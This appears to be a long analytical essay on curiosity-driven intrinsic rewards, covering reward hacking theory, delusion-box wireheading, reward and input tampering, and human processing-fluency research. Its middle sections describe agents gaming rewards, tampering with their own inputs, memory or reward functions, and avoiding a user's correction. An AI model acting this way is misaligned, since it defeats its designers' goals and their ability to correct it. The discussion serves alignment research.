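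A less strict rule would exclude only data from devices that the agent has built. But scientists also build devices, such as telescopes and particle colliders, because they can't predict the output. The rule would have to allow the collider and forbid the cipher machine. The obvious difference is that people use the collider to learn something they want to know about the world, and the compression formula has no term for that.

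The third reply is that people enjoy artificial puzzles too. The author of a crossword or a detective story hides an answer so that someone else can enjoy finding it. If people do this, an agent that makes puzzles for itself is no evidence against compression progress as a theory of human curiosity. But the theory still has to explain which puzzles people enjoy. Suppose a reader sees a page of 3,000 random-looking digits and then learns that they are the digits of pi, starting at the millionth decimal place. Storing the digits separately takes nearly 10,000 bits, while the explanation fits on one line. According to the theory, a second page starting at the two-millionth place should be almost as rewarding, but few readers would want a third page.

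This is an intuition, not an experiment, and Rayhawk's objection relies on a similar intuition. A defender of the theory could answer that the reader can't calculate the digits in her head, so her brain has not really compressed anything. That might save the theory for people, but not for a machine that can calculate them.

Looks offers a further explanation, based on how people discount later rewards. In ordinary discounting, each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Research suggests that humans and many animals instead discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r / (1 + t). Such a person prefers a reward of 5 now to one of 8 at the next step, because 8 ÷ 2 is only 4. Ten steps earlier, the same person would have preferred the 8, because 8 ÷ 12 is more than 5 ÷ 11. People therefore tend to take the quick reward and spoil the larger one, as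 when a reader turns to the last page of a detective story.

Looks proposes that, for this reason, people most enjoy experiences that control how fast they can make progress. A good detective story reveals its clues gradually, while a key reveals everything at once. The two-page paper doesn't test this idea, which would be hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that people like working things out for themselves.

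Even if the third reply succeeds, it defends compression progress only as a description of people. Someone who spends the evening on crosswords will eventually stop because they also want dinner and company, but an agent whose only goal is compression progress has nothing to draw it away from its puzzles.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

Some people regard curiosity as a safeguard. Schmidhuber has argued in interviews that very intelligent, curious AIs would be fascinated by life and human civilisation, at least until they fully understood them. When Elon Musk introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he similarly argued that the safest AI would be as curious as possible about the universe, and that it would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without.

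The argument is more plausible than it may sound, because an agent that wants to keep learning has a reason not to destroy things it could still learn from, particularly if it can't replace them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that some natural phenomena, including biological systems and the weather, offer an "almost endless well of regularities", because each discovery leads to new puzzles. Human societies probably do too, since they keep producing new languages, theories and works of art. A curious agent might even prefer to leave people alone because interference could spoil the evidence, just as a biologist may avoid disturbing the animals she is studying.

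This gives the agent some reason to keep people in existence, but no reason to want their lives to go well. A biologist can find mice fascinating and still infect them with a disease to see what happens. An agent could learn a great deal about people from an epidemic or a war. If it avoided interfering with people so as not to spoil the evidence, it would also refrain from curing their diseases. It might learn exactly what people want, since that would help it predict them, and still have no inclination to give it to them.

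The agent might also lose interest, because a reward for progress falls to zero once the agent has learned all it can. Schmidhuber's own qualification allows for this possibility. Even before then, the agent might learn nearly as much from recordings and a small population as from billions of people living freely.

People would also have to compete with other sources of reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give artificial examples of the same endless richness, such as the Mandelbrot set, an infinitely detailed shape that comes from a very short formula, and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. Both need only a computer, whereas people need a habitable planet. The encryption device would be an even stronger competitor, because the agent can already predict some of what people do and will never be able to compress some of the rest, so watching them would earn it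 less reward than watching encrypted 1s. If the agent could use the same energy and materials for people or for the device, it would get more reward by using them for the device.

The claim that curiosity makes AI safe therefore needs some way to rule out puzzles the agent makes for itself. Giving observations of people a high weight would make the agent keep studying them, but the people it studied could still be miserable. A designer who wanted the agent to care how people fare would have to reward that too, and the added reward, rather than curiosity, would then protect them.

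## When maximising the signal is a failure

An agent that watches endless card games because its designer rewards learning progress is doing exactly what earns the reward. It fails only by some other standard, usually the outcome the designer wanted the reward to produce. Researchers have precisely defined when a reward and the intended goal can diverge in this way.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

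Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) is its expected return under R₂. The pair is hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ increases the agent's proxy reward but decreases the true reward, which is what the designer wanted. If no two policies have this property, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

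Whether learning progress is hackable depends on what it is a proxy for. Suppose an agent in a maze has only two policies. Walking to the exit gives it 2 bits of learning progress and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Watching card games on a television gives it 20 bits, but it never gets out. If the true reward is task success, the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite order, so the pair is hackable. If the designer only wanted the agent to learn as much as possible, the proxy and the true reward would be the same, and watching television would be the right choice.

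Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable pairs of rewards are rare. They call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same amount. If the agent can use any policy, including those that leave some actions to chance, a non-trivial proxy and a non-trivial true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

Chance makes the condition this strict. Suppose the agent now has three policies:

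| Policy | Learning progress | Chance of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the maze, then leave | 10 bits | 100% |
| Follow a memorised route | 0 bits | 50% |
| Stand still | 0 bits | 0% |

Learning progress is the same for the memorised route and standing still, but it is never higher for a worse policy than for a better one, so the pair is unhackable. The pair becomes hackable if the agent can also explore one time in five and otherwise stand still. This policy has higher expected learning progress than the memorised route, at 2 bits, but its 20 per cent chance of reaching the exit is less than half that of the memorised route.

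Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem. If the number of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. Skalse and colleagues stated this for nearly any finite set, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy leads to each state and action, not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the correction excludes the two-policy maze. If the designer prefers one of those two policies, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way he does or prefers the wrong one.

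A hackable pair does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that an agent would almost never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change, so it does little harm if the dishwashing reward ranks such a policy too low. The theorem also covers only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action. Learning progress depends on what the agent already knows, so the theorem applies to it only if the state includes the agent's knowledge.

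*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, learning progress is not hackable in the three-policy maze, because the policy with the most progress also reaches the exit every time. Learning progress would still be hackable in the maze with the television if the reference policy walked to the exit.

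### Rewards that are good only as means

If an intrinsic reward is only a tool, the designer should choose whichever one leads to the best results. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define an optimal reward in this way:

r* = the reward function r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns from r, and F is its fitness, a score for how well that life went. The average is over a range of environments. The agent never tries to maximise F, just as an animal may enjoy play without any thought of its descendants.

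The researchers tested the idea in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Two corners each contained a box, and which corners these were changed from one agent's life to the next. Opening a closed box left it half open for one step, during which the agent could eat the food inside and gain one point of fitness. After that the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The researchers searched more than 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

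In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps but food appeared only in the second half. The best reward the researchers found gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so it favoured opening boxes even when there was no food. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes during the first half and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on whether they ate had to start learning at step 10,000. An observer who watched only the first half might have concluded that the box-opening agents were gaming their reward, because they collected it without any gain in fitness.

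Another experiment shows that such a reward can easily be too strong. Eating was again the only source of fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and performance fell quickly if the penalty was larger or smaller. With some other rewards, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but drank at the expense of eating.

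Both worlds were designed so that an indirect reward could help, and neither experiment tested learning progress. Indirect rewards can help because the agent has limits. An agent that could find the best policy by itself would gain nothing from a separate reward for opening boxes. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the choice of an agent's rewards as a design problem, judged by the designer's goals.

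The designer can also train a neural network to produce the reward, as in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019). An agent starts each life with a random policy and learns only from this intrinsic reward. An outer loop adjusts the network so that later agents earn more extrinsic reward over their whole lives. In one grid world, a life lasted 200 episodes and an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout. The ideal reward there leads the agent to unvisited places until it finds the goal, and then back to the goal in every later episode. To make this possible, the network receives the agent's entire history, including earlier episodes.

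Zheng and colleagues found that rewards for seeking information emerged when they helped with the task. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and in environments where actions had different effects, whereas copied policies did not transfer well. These were small proof-of-concept experiments. If exploration had never helped with the training tasks, the outer loop's training would not have favoured rewarding it.

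A designer who already has an exploration bonus can instead turn it down when it stops helping. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require that the policy trained with the bonus earn as much extrinsic reward as the best policy trained without it. Since nobody knows in advance how much that is, they train two policies side by side. One maximises only the extrinsic reward, and the other maximises

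(1 + α)r^e + r^i

where r^e is the extrinsic reward, r^i is the bonus and α (alpha) is adjusted during training. If the policy with the bonus earns less extrinsic reward than the other policy, α rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. If it earns more, α falls. The bonus never disappears from the formula, but at α = 9 the extrinsic reward has ten times its original weight. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each turn ends when the objective stops improving.

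Chen and colleagues used random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, as the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, an agent with an ordinary fixed bonus did much better than one without a bonus. In James Bond, the agent without a bonus did better. The adjustable version matched the better agent in both games, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because the comparison policy may be poor. It also relies on comparing extrinsic rewards, so it can't be used to distinguish a useful bonus from a useless one until at least one policy has found some extrinsic reward.

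### Understanding for its own sake

All these methods treat learning as a means, but many people think understanding is worth having for its own sake. Someone may want to know how the universe began without expecting to use the answer. Imagine two people who are equally happy and successful and feel equally well informed, but one is right about the world and the other is wrong about almost everything. If the first life seems better, it can't be because of happiness, success or feeling well informed.

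On this view, the agent in front of the television may not have failed, since it did learn the rules of the card games. But knowledge of ten thousand invented games seems worth much less than knowing why people fall ill, even if both save the same number of bits. A defender could reply that understanding means seeing how one thing explains many others, and the rules of unrelated games don't explain one another. That may be right, but learning progress doesn't measure how much a piece of knowledge explains.

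A reward for progress is also an odd way to value understanding, because it rewards only gaining understanding, while people who want understanding want to have it. An agent that knew everything from the start would earn nothing, while one that kept forgetting and relearning a single fact could earn a great deal if progress were clipped so that forgetting carried no penalty. People who value knowledge for itself and people who value it only for its uses can therefore agree that the forgetful agent has failed, though they may disagree about the agent watching card games.

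In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) describes an artificial agent whose final goal is to explore its whole world. It needs no teacher or outside reward. Orseau proves that, under certain conditions, the agent eventually explores as well as possible. This doesn't settle whether exploring is a good final goal, but the agent has an advantage over others when it can deceive itself.

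### The delusion box

So far the agent's senses have worked normally. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what an agent would do if it could control its own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but at each step the agent writes a program for it that can alter or replace the agent's observations.

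Ring and Orseau compare four agents with different aims, all based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step and leave its other observations unchanged, so it still sees the world. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ from leaving the box unused if it exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), which assumes the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

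The goal-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached a goal, and the reward's value halves with each step it takes. If the real route takes ten steps but three false observations from the box would also earn the reward, the agent gains by trying the box as soon as it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. It can program the box to show only zeros and then predict zeros forever. This is the dark room problem again, except that the agent creates the predictable input itself. Ring and Orseau also explain why it would find this solution before it understood the world. Each wrong prediction rules out possible worlds that hold at least half of the remaining probability. An agent that at first gives its actual world a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ may therefore need about 100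 mistakes to identify it. If it gives all worlds with a box a combined probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, it needs only about 10 mistakes to conclude that there is a box, and after that, continuing to observe the world risks more mistakes.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant future step. Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, all with a box. If the agent makes the box show zeros, it sees zeros in every world, so all eight remain. If it tries a door that is locked in four of them, only four remain. The agent can't learn anything about the world outside from the box, so it has no reason to keep using it.

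Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments, not formal proofs. Their knowledge-seeker is an ideal version that already knows its environment when it plans, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also claim only that it will not use the box consistently. Still, the difference between the last two agents doesn't depend on how clever they are. The knowledge-seeker has to observe the world to earn reward, because its reward comes from narrowing down what the world is like, while the other agent is rewarded when nothing surprises it, which it can achieve by using the box.

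They then allow the environment to change the agent's code, so the agent has something to lose. The prediction-seeker now faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it must look outside to notice threats, but looking leads to wrong predictions. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive to keep learning, but survival alone gives it no knowledge. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports this only in that the agent would see the world accurately, and such an agent may still do great harm to people.

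### Noise and new patterns

The original knowledge-seeker has a weakness when the world contains chance. It tries to minimise the probability of its whole history, and each toss of a fair coin halves that probability, even if the agent already knows the coin is fair. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls such agents "entropy-seeking" and notes that noise distracts them.

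In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a version that maximises information gain instead. They proved that it doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a small grid world with a source of random signals next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

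A box that produces new patterns is a harder test than one that shows zeros or noise. With unlimited computing power, the agent knows what its own program will produce before running it, so the output teaches it nothing, however complicated the pattern. A real agent has to work out what the program will produce. It could program the box to deal card games with rules drawn from a long calculation, and its predictions would improve as it learned each game. It could also use the box for the encryption trick. Ring and Orseau's result therefore gives little assurance about agents that can't foresee what their own programs will do.

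If the box can also use randomness, the result depends on what the agent's hypotheses are about. Suppose the box picks a new biased coin every hour and shows the agent a thousand tosses. If the hypotheses are about the current coin, the agent gains information every hour for ever. If they are about the whole procedure, it gains nothing once it knows how the box picks coins, because the bias of each new coin is then more noise. A designer could prevent this loop by choosing the second kind of hypothesis, but to prevent all such loops, the designer would have to foresee every such procedure or give the agent enough computing power to consider them all.

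### Editing the memory or the measure

The knowledge-seeker also assumes that its record of the past is safe. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. If the reward depends on how many worlds the agent has ruled out by the end, erasing a discovery lowers the reward. But if the agent is rewarded for each improvement, it can erase its memory and earn the same reward again. Signed progress doesn't prevent this if the agent can also edit its old test score, because it can then hide the loss or make the old score look worse than it was.

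Everitt and colleagues provide a way to classify these cases. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates the reward, or corrupts the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but alters how its inputs relate to the world, beyond the range the designer intended. The delusion box is one of their examples. If the agent does neither and finds a situation that earns too much reward, it is gaming the reward. The table applies these categories to learning progress.

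| What the agent does | Type |
|---|---|
| Watches endless card games instead of leaving the maze | Gaming |
| Builds a cipher machine and studies its output | Gaming |
| Has the box replace its view of the world with puzzles | Input tampering |
| Makes the record of its old errors look worse | Input tampering |
| Erases its memory and relearns the contents | Input tampering, if the designer assumed the memory would stay intact |
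| Rewrites the program that calculates progress | Reward function tampering |

An agent that forgets because it spent its time on something else has not tampered with anything, even if it earns the same reward when it relearns the material. Skalse and colleagues treat all tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the recorded reward as the proxy. They add that the distinction between tampering and gaming is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whenever its effects are visible in the state.

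The type matters because the remedies differ. Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy for reward function tampering to Schmidhuber, who suggested in 2007 that an agent should judge future plans by its current reward function. In their example, an agent in a grid world should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the reward function itself by visiting certain squares. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

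The same rule would stop a curious agent from rewriting its measure of progress, because a false score is not progress by its current measure. It wouldn't stop the agent from erasing its memory if the current measure doesn't count losses. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, as judged by its current predictive model, instead of on raw observations. An agent that taped pictures of diamonds over its camera would then get no reward, because it would know they were pictures. This approach is hard to apply to learning progress, which is measured by comparing the current model with a later one. If the agent judges every plan as though its model will stay the same, it can't expect any progress.

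## Why easy processing feels good to people

People can't observe their own prediction errors directly, but they can feel how easy something is to take in. Psychologists call this feeling processing fluency. Clear type makes a word easy to see, and a predictable ending makes a sentence easy to understand. In 2003 psychologists proposed that fluency is mildly pleasant in itself, and in 2004 Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman extended the proposal into a theory of beauty. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman explain in *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (2024) that many features that make things attractive, such as symmetry, repetition and typicality, also make them easy to process.

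If the theory is right, people have something like a built-in intrinsic reward for easy processing. The reward depends on how easy processing is, not on how much easier it has become, like the reward for low error that favoured the mastered song in the earlier table.

### Smiles too small to see

Early experiments relied on ratings. In one, people pronounced a word faster and rated it more pleasant when it completed a predictable sentence ("stormy seas tossed the boat") than when it completed an odd one ("stormy seas tossed the lamp"). In other experiments, researchers made pictures easier to see by raising the contrast or showing them for slightly longer.

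Ratings can't rule out the possibility that ease is a neutral feeling that people interpret to fit the question. Someone asked how much she likes a picture would take the feeling as a sign of liking, but if asked about her negative reactions, she would take it as a sign of those. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, tested this by recording the electrical activity of facial muscles. The cheek muscle used in smiling becomes more active when people feel something positive, and the brow muscle when they feel something negative, even if the face doesn't visibly move.

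In the first study, 16 students looked at 20 drawings of things such as a horse or an aeroplane, partly obscured by dots. Before each drawing, an outline flashed up for about 16 milliseconds, and none of the students noticed it. The outline matched the drawing half the time, which made the drawing easier to recognise. Half the students rated their positive reactions from 1 to 4, averaging 2.46 for the easier drawings and 2.19 for the others. Their cheek muscles were also more active after the easier drawings. The other students rated their negative reactions, and ease made no difference to their ratings or muscle activity.

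In the second study, 22 students saw pictures for 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds. Longer exposure led to more activity in the cheek muscle and higher ratings, although again no student noticed the difference. The brow muscle did not respond in either study.

These results count against the sceptical explanation, which predicts no muscle response and stronger negative ratings from students who focused on their negative reactions. But the first study had only eight students in each group. Its reported p-value of 0.03 for the difference in ratings fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students who focused on negative reactions also showed no trace of a smile, which is odd if ease automatically causes pleasure. Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that these students were not keeping track of their positive feelings. If so, the response depends partly on what people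 attend to.

Later experiments found similar effects with other materials. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes one in which Topolinski and colleagues showed people sets of three words. Some sets had a hidden connection. For example, "salt", "wave" and "deep" all suggest the sea. After people read the connected sets, their cheek muscles were more active and their brow muscles relaxed. This supports a link between ease and feeling. The relaxed brow differs from the earlier result, and suggests that ease may also reduce negative feelings.

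Yoo and colleagues review a wider range of evidence and conclude that the original theory was too simple. How easy something is to process depends on what a person is trying to do. People found androgynous faces easy to process and liked them when they only had to detect a face, but disliked the same faces when they had to sort faces into male and female. Ease can also make a bad thing seem worse. In one experiment, people rated patterns from a negative category more negatively when they could recognise them more easily. Researchers still disagree about whether ease adds some pleasure in such cases or only strengthens people's reaction to the content, good or bad.

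### Why ease might be worth feeling

Winkielman and Cacioppo offer several reasons why easy processing might feel good. Ease may be a sign that a person is making progress towards recognising something, and the pleasure encourages her to finish recognising it. It may be a sign that she has the knowledge to deal with her situation. Or it may be a sign that she has met something before, and familiar things are more likely to be harmless. Yoo and colleagues add that easy processing uses little energy.

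On most of these explanations, ease is a proxy for something else that matters, and the experiments show how easily the two can come apart. A drawing of a horse is no safer or more familiar because it stays on the screen for an extra 200 milliseconds, yet the students liked it more. Advertisers can do the same with a clear typeface or a name that is easy to pronounce. (The next section covers the errors of judgement this can cause.)

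### A reward or a cue?

Even if ease feels pleasant, it may not work like the rewards given to artificial agents. A reward steers choice, so if ease were one, people should seek it out, return to it and give up other things to get it. It may instead be only a cue, which people use as evidence when they judge something. For example, the smell of fresh bread can lead someone to conclude that a bakery is good without making her seek out the smell for its own sake.

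Some evidence fits the idea that easy processing is itself a reward. Carr, Rotteveel and Winkielman (2016) report that perceptual ease facilitates approach movements, which suggests it affects action as well as ratings. According to Yoo and colleagues, people are also more likely to buy shares with easily pronounced stock symbols. But an investor might do this because an easy symbol seems familiar and therefore safe, in which case the ease is a cue rather than a reward.

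Liking also depends on how easily people think they are processing something. Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015), in *Do I really feel it?*, showed people line drawings with false readings of their skin's electrical conductance, which supposedly revealed how easily they were processing each one. People liked a drawing more when the reading indicated ease, even though the reading did not make the drawing easier to see. How long the drawings stayed on the screen also affected liking, so actual ease still had an effect.

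An experiment could separate the two possibilities by measuring choices instead of ratings. Suppose people can press either of two buttons as often as they like. Both show equally interesting pictures, but one shows them more clearly, and the experimenter explains that the screen causes the difference. If ease is only a cue to the quality of the pictures, the explanation should remove most of the preference for the clearer button. If ease is a reward, people should keep pressing that button, even if it takes some extra effort. The muscle recordings can't distinguish the two possibilities because they measure a feeling, not what a person would do to have it again.

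### Being at ease and becoming at ease

The 2004 theory ties pleasure to how easy something currently is to process, and Schmidhuber's theory of beauty is similar. His *Driven by Compression Progress* suggests that an observer stores a typical face and records how each new face differs from it. A face close to the typical one takes fewer bits to record and should therefore look more beautiful.

López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, tested a modern version of this idea. They trained neural networks to turn a picture of a face into a short code and then rebuild the picture from the code. The cost of processing a face x is

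cost(x) = D(x) + R(x)

where D is the error in the rebuilt picture and R is the divergence of the face's code from the distribution of codes the network treats as normal. A face is easy if both are low. The networks never saw any ratings of attractiveness during training. Across 597 new faces, ease had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.31 with human ratings, depending on which collection of faces the researchers had used for training. The correlation was positive for all 12 networks in each of eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender.

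The effect is consistent but small, since correlations of this size account for only 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in ratings. A simple measure of how typical a face's shape is predicted the ratings about as well, with a correlation of 0.27. When López and Triesch fitted a direction in the networks' codes to the human ratings, it predicted the ratings of other faces much better, with a correlation of about 0.53, so ease captures only part of the information about attractiveness in the codes. The networks also stopped learning before they processed the faces, so the study tests whether people prefer faces that are easy to process, but not whether they enjoy it when processing gets easier.

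Other researchers tie pleasure to change. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define how good or bad a feeling is as

valence = −dF/dt

where F is free energy, the upper limit on surprise, and dF/dt is the rate at which it changes. Falling free energy feels good, rising free energy feels bad, and constant free energy feels neutral, whether it is high or low. Suppose F takes the values 8, 7, 5, 4 and 4. The fall first speeds up from 1 to 2, which Joffily and Coricelli identify with hope. It then slows to 1, which they identify with happiness, and when it stops the feeling is neutral. If F rises, fear goes with a rise that speeds up and unhappiness with one that slows down. Relief comes when F stops rising and begins to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and begins to rise.

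In this account, the feeling also controls how fast the agent learns. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed, so the agent should learn faster and rely less on its old beliefs. When free energy falls, it can learn more slowly. The feeling can control learning this way even if the agent doesn't seek it as a reward. *How mood tunes prediction* extends the idea to moods, which it links to how a person expects free energy to change over time.

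This formula measures signed progress, so rises and falls in free energy cancel, as they do for artificial agents. If a crossword raises a person's free energy by 5 when she first reads the clues and lowers it by 5 as she solves them, the changes add up to zero. People would then gain nothing overall from puzzling themselves, which makes it hard to explain why they buy crosswords. One possible explanation relies on the fact that Joffily and Coricelli calculate valence separately for each level of a person's model of the world, from simple sensations to abstract beliefs. A solver may be puzzled by a clue while becoming more confident that she can finish the grid. Similarly, Sander Van de Cruys and colleagues, as summarised by Yoo and colleagues, suggest that people accept uncertainty because they look forward to resolving it, and because coping with it makes them more confident of managing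 uncertainty in future.

Some versions of the theory compare ease with what the person expected. Suppose a viewer's error for a painting is 2 bits, the same as a moment ago, but she had expected 3. She has made no progress, but the painting is easier than she expected. Memory researchers have found that this kind of surprise, rather than the level of ease, makes new things seem familiar, and Yoo and colleagues cite similar findings for preferences. They also describe Brouillet and Friston's proposal that people consciously feel ease only when it is surprising.

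The accounts disagree most clearly about things that stay easy to process. According to the 2004 theory, people keep enjoying typical faces and harmonious chords even after learning exactly how easy these will be. If pleasure depends on change or surprise, the enjoyment should fade. Yoo and colleagues call the 2004 claim plausible but note that nobody had tested it.

In *Beauty at a glance* (2017), people continuously rated their pleasure while they looked at images for between 1 and 30 seconds. Their pleasure rose to a steady level, stayed there while the image was visible, and then fell. Recognising an image takes far less than 30 seconds, so a reward for recognition alone should have faded sooner. This is only some indirect evidence, because the viewers may have kept finding new details and the study did not vary how easy the images were to process. The brief smiles that Winkielman and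 Cacioppo recorded don't help to show whether the pleasure outlasts recognition, because their pictures disappeared in less than a second.

Art that never becomes clear is a problem for both accounts. Some viewers enjoy ambiguous works even when they can't settle on an interpretation, so their enjoyment can't come from ease or a final gain in ease. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the value of ease depends on a person's goals. They predict that people will like an ambiguous painting if they only want to think about it and dislike it if they want to reach a conclusion, though they say this is untested. Some related evidence comes from an experiment in which people in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns to typical ones, while a control group did not.

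### Why people get bored

People tire of songs they hear repeatedly, even though repetition makes a song easier to process, so ease can't be all that matters. *The Aesthetic Appreciation of Multi-Stable Images* summarises a partial explanation from Reber and colleagues. When something is obviously simple, people may realise that their good feeling comes from the ease and not attribute it to the object. They also expect the object to be easy to process, which weakens the effect. This explains why people might rate a simple pattern as less beautiful, but not why they would want to stop looking at it.

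Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr proposed in 2015 that liking has two stages. The first is an immediate, automatic reaction, which is pleasant if something is easy to process. A person who then thinks about it further may find it interesting, because it becomes less difficult to process. Wallpaper can therefore be pleasant but uninteresting, while a difficult painting can be unpleasant at first and interesting later. Their 2017 paper, *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, tested the model with abstract art at three levels of ease. They varied whether people processed the art automatically or deliberately, and measured pleasure and interest separately. They argue that earlier studies contradicted one another because those studies asked only about liking, which mixes pleasure with interest. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (2024) reports further support for the model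 from people's descriptions of their experience and from physiological measurements.

Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan combine both kinds of pleasure in one formula. Their model, which they published in full in 2022, treats aesthetic value as a sign of progress towards perceiving and predicting the world well. In the version that Brielmann and Dayan (2021) present in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, and with equal weight on the two parts, the value of an experience is

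A = r + ΔV

The first part, r, is the logarithm of the probability that the person's current model gives to what she is perceiving, so it measures present ease. V is the average ease she can expect in future, and ΔV is the change in V because of what she has just learned. They calculate V as

V = K − KL(p^T ‖ p^X)

where p^T is the distribution of things she expects to meet in the long run, p^X is the distribution her current model predicts, and K is a constant. V rises as her model comes closer to what she expects to meet.

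Suppose songs differ only in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 10. A listener's model centres on 2, but she expects future music to centre on 6. Both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and each song she hears moves her model's centre a fifth of the way towards that song's complexity. Ignoring constants, r is minus half the squared distance from the song to her model's centre, and V is minus half the squared distance from her model's centre to 6.

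| Complexity of the song | Present ease, r | Change in expected ease, ΔV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.82 | −1.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 1.52 | −0.48 |
| 6 | −8.00 | 2.88 | −5.12 |

A perfectly familiar song scores a total of 0, which doesn't mean that it gives no pleasure. The listener should choose the song at 3, which is slightly harder than what she is used to. The song at 1 is just as easy for her now, but it moves her model in the wrong direction. The song at 6 would teach her the most, but it is much too hard for her now.

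Boredom could arise in the same example. By the tenth hearing of the song at 3, present ease has improved from −0.50 to −0.01, but the gain from learning has fallen from 0.78 to 0.08, so the total is 0.07. Once she has fully mastered it, the total is 0. The song at 4 would now score 0.08, so she should move on to it.

Brielmann and Dayan's simulations reproduced known effects of repetition, complexity and symmetry on people's ratings. This is encouraging, but a two-part model can fit more patterns than a one-part model, and fitting known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that earlier images affected later beauty ratings when the images were alike but not when they were diverse, and suggests that the model's learning component might explain the difference.

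The model also doesn't explain why people get tired of a song when they have nothing better to learn. Once the listener's own model centres on 6, she has nothing left to learn, and the easiest song becomes the best one however often she plays it. This does fit Brielmann and Dayan's observation that people choose the same things over and over.

The learning part of the formula also depends on Brielmann and Dayan's assumption that p^T, the listener's idea of the future, is stable. If she could change it, she could decide to hear nothing but songs at 2 for the rest of her life. V would rise from −8 to 0 at once, the largest gain possible, although she would have learned nothing about music.

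## Feeling of understanding without understanding

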